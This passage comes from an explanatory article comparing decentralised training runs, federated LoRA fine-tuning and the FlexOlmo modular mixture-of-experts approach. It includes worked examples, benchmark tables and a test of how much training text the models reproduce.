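| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 5% | Part of the model |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 0.001 trillion | 0.1% | Part of the model |

Cruz's *Orion-100B* presents its model as a demonstration that the system works, and the developers stopped training after about two days to limit the cost. The company 0G advertises 107 billion weights for DiLoCoX, but its own comparison lists DiLoCoX as a training framework and Covenant-72B as a trained model. The Bittensor subnetwork that hosted Covenant-72B has a 110-billion-weight successor, but greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* reports that it was still untrained, with random weights.

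All of these are small beside the largest data-centre runs. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts the gap in computing at a factor of about 1,000. Its comparison included INTELLECT-1, Consilience and an earlier Pluralis model. Adding Covenant-72B would not change the gap much, since by the measure above it used less than twice as much computing as Consilience.

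### Pooled processors, public text

Covenant-72B's participants contributed no training text. The organisers took most of the text from DCLM, a public collection of web pages, prepared it in advance and assigned portions for participants to download. The trainers of Consilience and Pluralis-8B also used public collections. Douillard and colleagues divided a public dataset themselves for their experiments. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, a survey by Dong, Jiang and colleagues, accordingly calls decentralised training of language models "resource-driven".

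These runs therefore share processors but not private knowledge. Any Covenant-72B participant could have downloaded all the text and trained the same model alone, though at the reported pace this would have taken about three and a half years, while the group needed roughly 80 days. The time saved is a real benefit of working together, but any large computer offers the same benefit, and it doesn't depend on the members knowing different things.

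Cruz, whose company Macrocosmos builds a rival system, doubts that such runs are as open as they appear. A Covenant-72B participant needed eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which cost about $50 an hour to rent. Cruz's run, Orion-100B, split the model into 16 stages, so each machine needed only one older processor, at $1.25 an hour, to hold a few layers. Each machine passed its intermediate results to the next. The developers rented the machines for that run, but *Agora* (2026), by the company Pluralis Research, reports splitting a model this way across volunteers' machines. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained Pluralis-8B, joining and leaving during the run. It finished close to a reference model trained in one place, and the group processed 63% as much text as a data centre would with the same computing power.

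In such a system, a member with a small computer can help train a model too large for that computer to hold. But the member's layers are useless without the others, and they learn from the same public text as everyone else's.

### Federated fine-tuning with small adapters

Organisations use private data more often at a later stage, when they adapt an existing model. They usually train LoRA add-ons, each of which changes a frozen block of weights by the product of two thin tables of numbers, B · A. If the server averages the B tables and the A tables separately, the resulting change can differ from the average of the clients' changes. Suppose each table holds a single number, and one client ends with B = 3 and A = 1 while another ends with B = 1 and A = 3. Both change the weight by 3, but the averaged tables, B = 2 and A = 2, change it by 4.

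*Co-VLA* (2026), which applies federated LoRA to robot control, describes several remedies. One is to freeze A at the same value for every party. Averaging B then gives exactly the average of the parties' changes, but the add-on can learn less.

In *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that federated LoRA can do substantially worse than federated training of all the weights when data are non-IID. They give two reasons. First, LoRA restricts each client to simple changes, but the average of several different simple changes is usually not simple, so the next round of LoRA training cannot express it. Second, each client's optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients, and because these are not synchronised, drift increases from round to round. Peng, Yu and colleagues propose their own method as a remedy, so they had a reason to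 look for weaknesses in LoRA.

This is compatible with Sherpa.ai's finding, in *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data*, that federated fine-tuning nearly matched pooled fine-tuning. Sherpa.ai used small add-ons (LoRA) for both, while Peng and colleagues compared such add-ons with full training. A federation can therefore match pooled LoRA and still fall short of full training. Sherpa.ai also did not test whether an attacker could extract training data from the updates.

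### How FlexOlmo fits separate modules together

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), most of them at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, designed *FlexOlmo* for organisations that hold text they can't share. Each owner trains a module once, on its own schedule, and sends it in, with no rounds or averaging.

FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts. A transformer consists of layers, each with an attention part, which gathers information from earlier words, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result. A mixture of experts has several feed-forward parts per layer, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for every token. For a token with the internal representation x, the layer computes

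y = Σᵢ pᵢ · Mᵢ(x)

where the sum runs over the chosen experts, Mᵢ(x) is expert i's output and pᵢ is its share. The router holds a list of numbers rᵢ for each expert, scores the expert by multiplying rᵢ with x, and turns the highest scores into shares that add up to 1.

Developers normally train all the experts and the router together on all the data. Averaging separately trained networks fails unless they share a start, and a shared start is not enough here either, because models that each train for long on different text drift apart. Shi and colleagues keep the modules compatible by holding most of the network still:

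1. They train a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text, and give every data owner a copy.
2. The owner builds a model with two experts, both copied from the public model's feed-forward parts.
3. The owner freezes the attention parts and the public expert, and trains only the second expert and its router list on private text. The list starts as a numerical summary of that text.
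4. To merge, the developers place all the experts side by side in the public model and stack their router lists.

All the experts therefore get their input from the same attention layers, and each was trained to complement the same public expert. When Shi and colleagues left out joint training with the public expert, the merged model's average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

A small example shows the merged router at work. Suppose the scores for a token in an equation are 2 for the mathematics expert, 1 for the public expert and 0 for the code expert, and the router picks two. Their shares are 0.73 and 0.27, so

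y = 0.73 · M_maths(x) + 0.27 · M_public(x)

If the owner of the mathematics data withdraws, the developers delete that expert and its list without having to retrain anything. The router then picks the public expert, with a share of 0.73, and the code expert, with a share of 0.27.

One weakness is that no owner compares the mathematics expert with the code expert, since each is trained alongside only the public expert. Shi and colleagues subtract a fixed amount from every private expert's score, so it must clearly outscore the public expert. They can also tune the router afterwards on public documents that resemble the private ones.

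### FlexOlmo against the alternatives

Shi and colleagues first merged the public expert with three others, trained on mathematics, code and educational text. The table gives average scores on 24 tests.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Best single specialist (mathematics) | 42.5 |
| Specialists' weights averaged equally | 39.6 |
| Specialists' weights averaged, with shares chosen for each input | 42.2 |
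| Ensemble of the specialists' predictions | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Mixture of experts trained on all the data, same training compute | 46.3 |
| Mixture of experts trained on all the data, twice the compute | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo outperformed every member model and every other merging method it was compared with. It also outperformed a model trained jointly with the same amount of computing, which was enough to use only half the data. A jointly trained model with enough computing to use all the data scored 3.7 points higher than FlexOlmo, so keeping the data apart did reduce performance.

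The full version combines seven private experts with the public one. It has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion for each token. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the ensemble. Shi and colleagues report a 41% gain over the public model, but these averages give 24%. Some of the gain may come from size, because the public model has only 7 billion weights. The jointly trained model is the fairer comparison because it is also a mixture of experts.

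On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the full version scored 60.4, against 56.5 for the best specialist and 55.9 for the public model. It compared less favourably with the specialists on their own subjects.

| Test | Specialist trained on that kind of text | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Writing poems | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Writing news | 77.7 | 80.7 |
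| Understanding scientific papers | 52.0 | 54.3 |

Shi and colleagues say FlexOlmo matches or surpasses the specialists on such tests, but it does so on only two of these five. An owner who cares only about mathematics would do better with the model it trained alone, like the Reddit users whose local models beat the shared one.

The researchers held all seven datasets themselves and treated them as private, so the experiment shows that the parts can be combined, not that companies would contribute them. It also lacks the most obvious comparison, a model trained by federated learning. Shi and colleagues averaged the finished specialists once, which worked badly, and dismissed federated learning for its cost and lower accuracy without running it. DiLoCo's clusters averaged their models every 500 steps and performed no worse when their text differed. Nobody has trained a model that way on FlexOlmo's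 datasets, so it is unclear how much of FlexOlmo's lead would remain.

### Dividing the work

In DiLoCo and its successors, all members do the same job on different text, and the finished model does not show which member contributed what. FlexOlmo comes closer to a division of labour. Each member supplies the part it knows best, and several parts contribute to each token, in different combinations at different layers. The router also provides a procedure for combining specialists' work, which Long's proposal lacked.

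FlexOlmo's experts are combined only when the model is in use. They can't learn from one another during training, and an owner who finds a better method can pass it on only by replacing its own module. With averaging, each DiLoCo cluster continues training from what all the others have learned. One Bittensor project used a contest instead of either method. To produce Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, participants repeatedly trained from the current best model, and a challenger replaced it only if it clearly predicted text better. Everyone then built on the winning model, and whatever the losing models had learned was discarded.

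FlexOlmo also misses some learning that would require everyone's data. Its attention layers don't change after the public stage, so private text never improves how the model relates words to each other. The model also grows with each new member and takes more computing to run. In a smaller version with three active experts, each token took 2.5 times as much computing as in an ordinary model the size of the public model. DiLoCo's finished model stays the same size however many clusters train it.

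FlexOlmo's members keep control of what they contributed. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at news writing but barely changed on unrelated tasks. Removing one member's influence from an averaged model is harder, because every member's data have affected every weight, and it would normally require training again without that member. Removal from FlexOlmo is most complete without the optional router tuning, which adjusts all the router lists together and so can leave a small trace of one member in the others' lists.

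Separate modules are also easier for both developers and attackers to inspect, because secure aggregation can't hide a part that has to stay separate. Shi and colleagues tried to extract training documents by giving models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical texts. The specialist model reproduced 1.6% of the texts almost exactly, and FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert reproduced 0.7%. A public model that wasn't trained on the texts reproduced 0.1%, by completing predictable passages. The researchers consider this acceptable for some owners and advise those with sensitive text to train their module with differential privacy. An owner who does so adds noise to a single module, without the updates from millions of phones that dilute the noise in Gboard.
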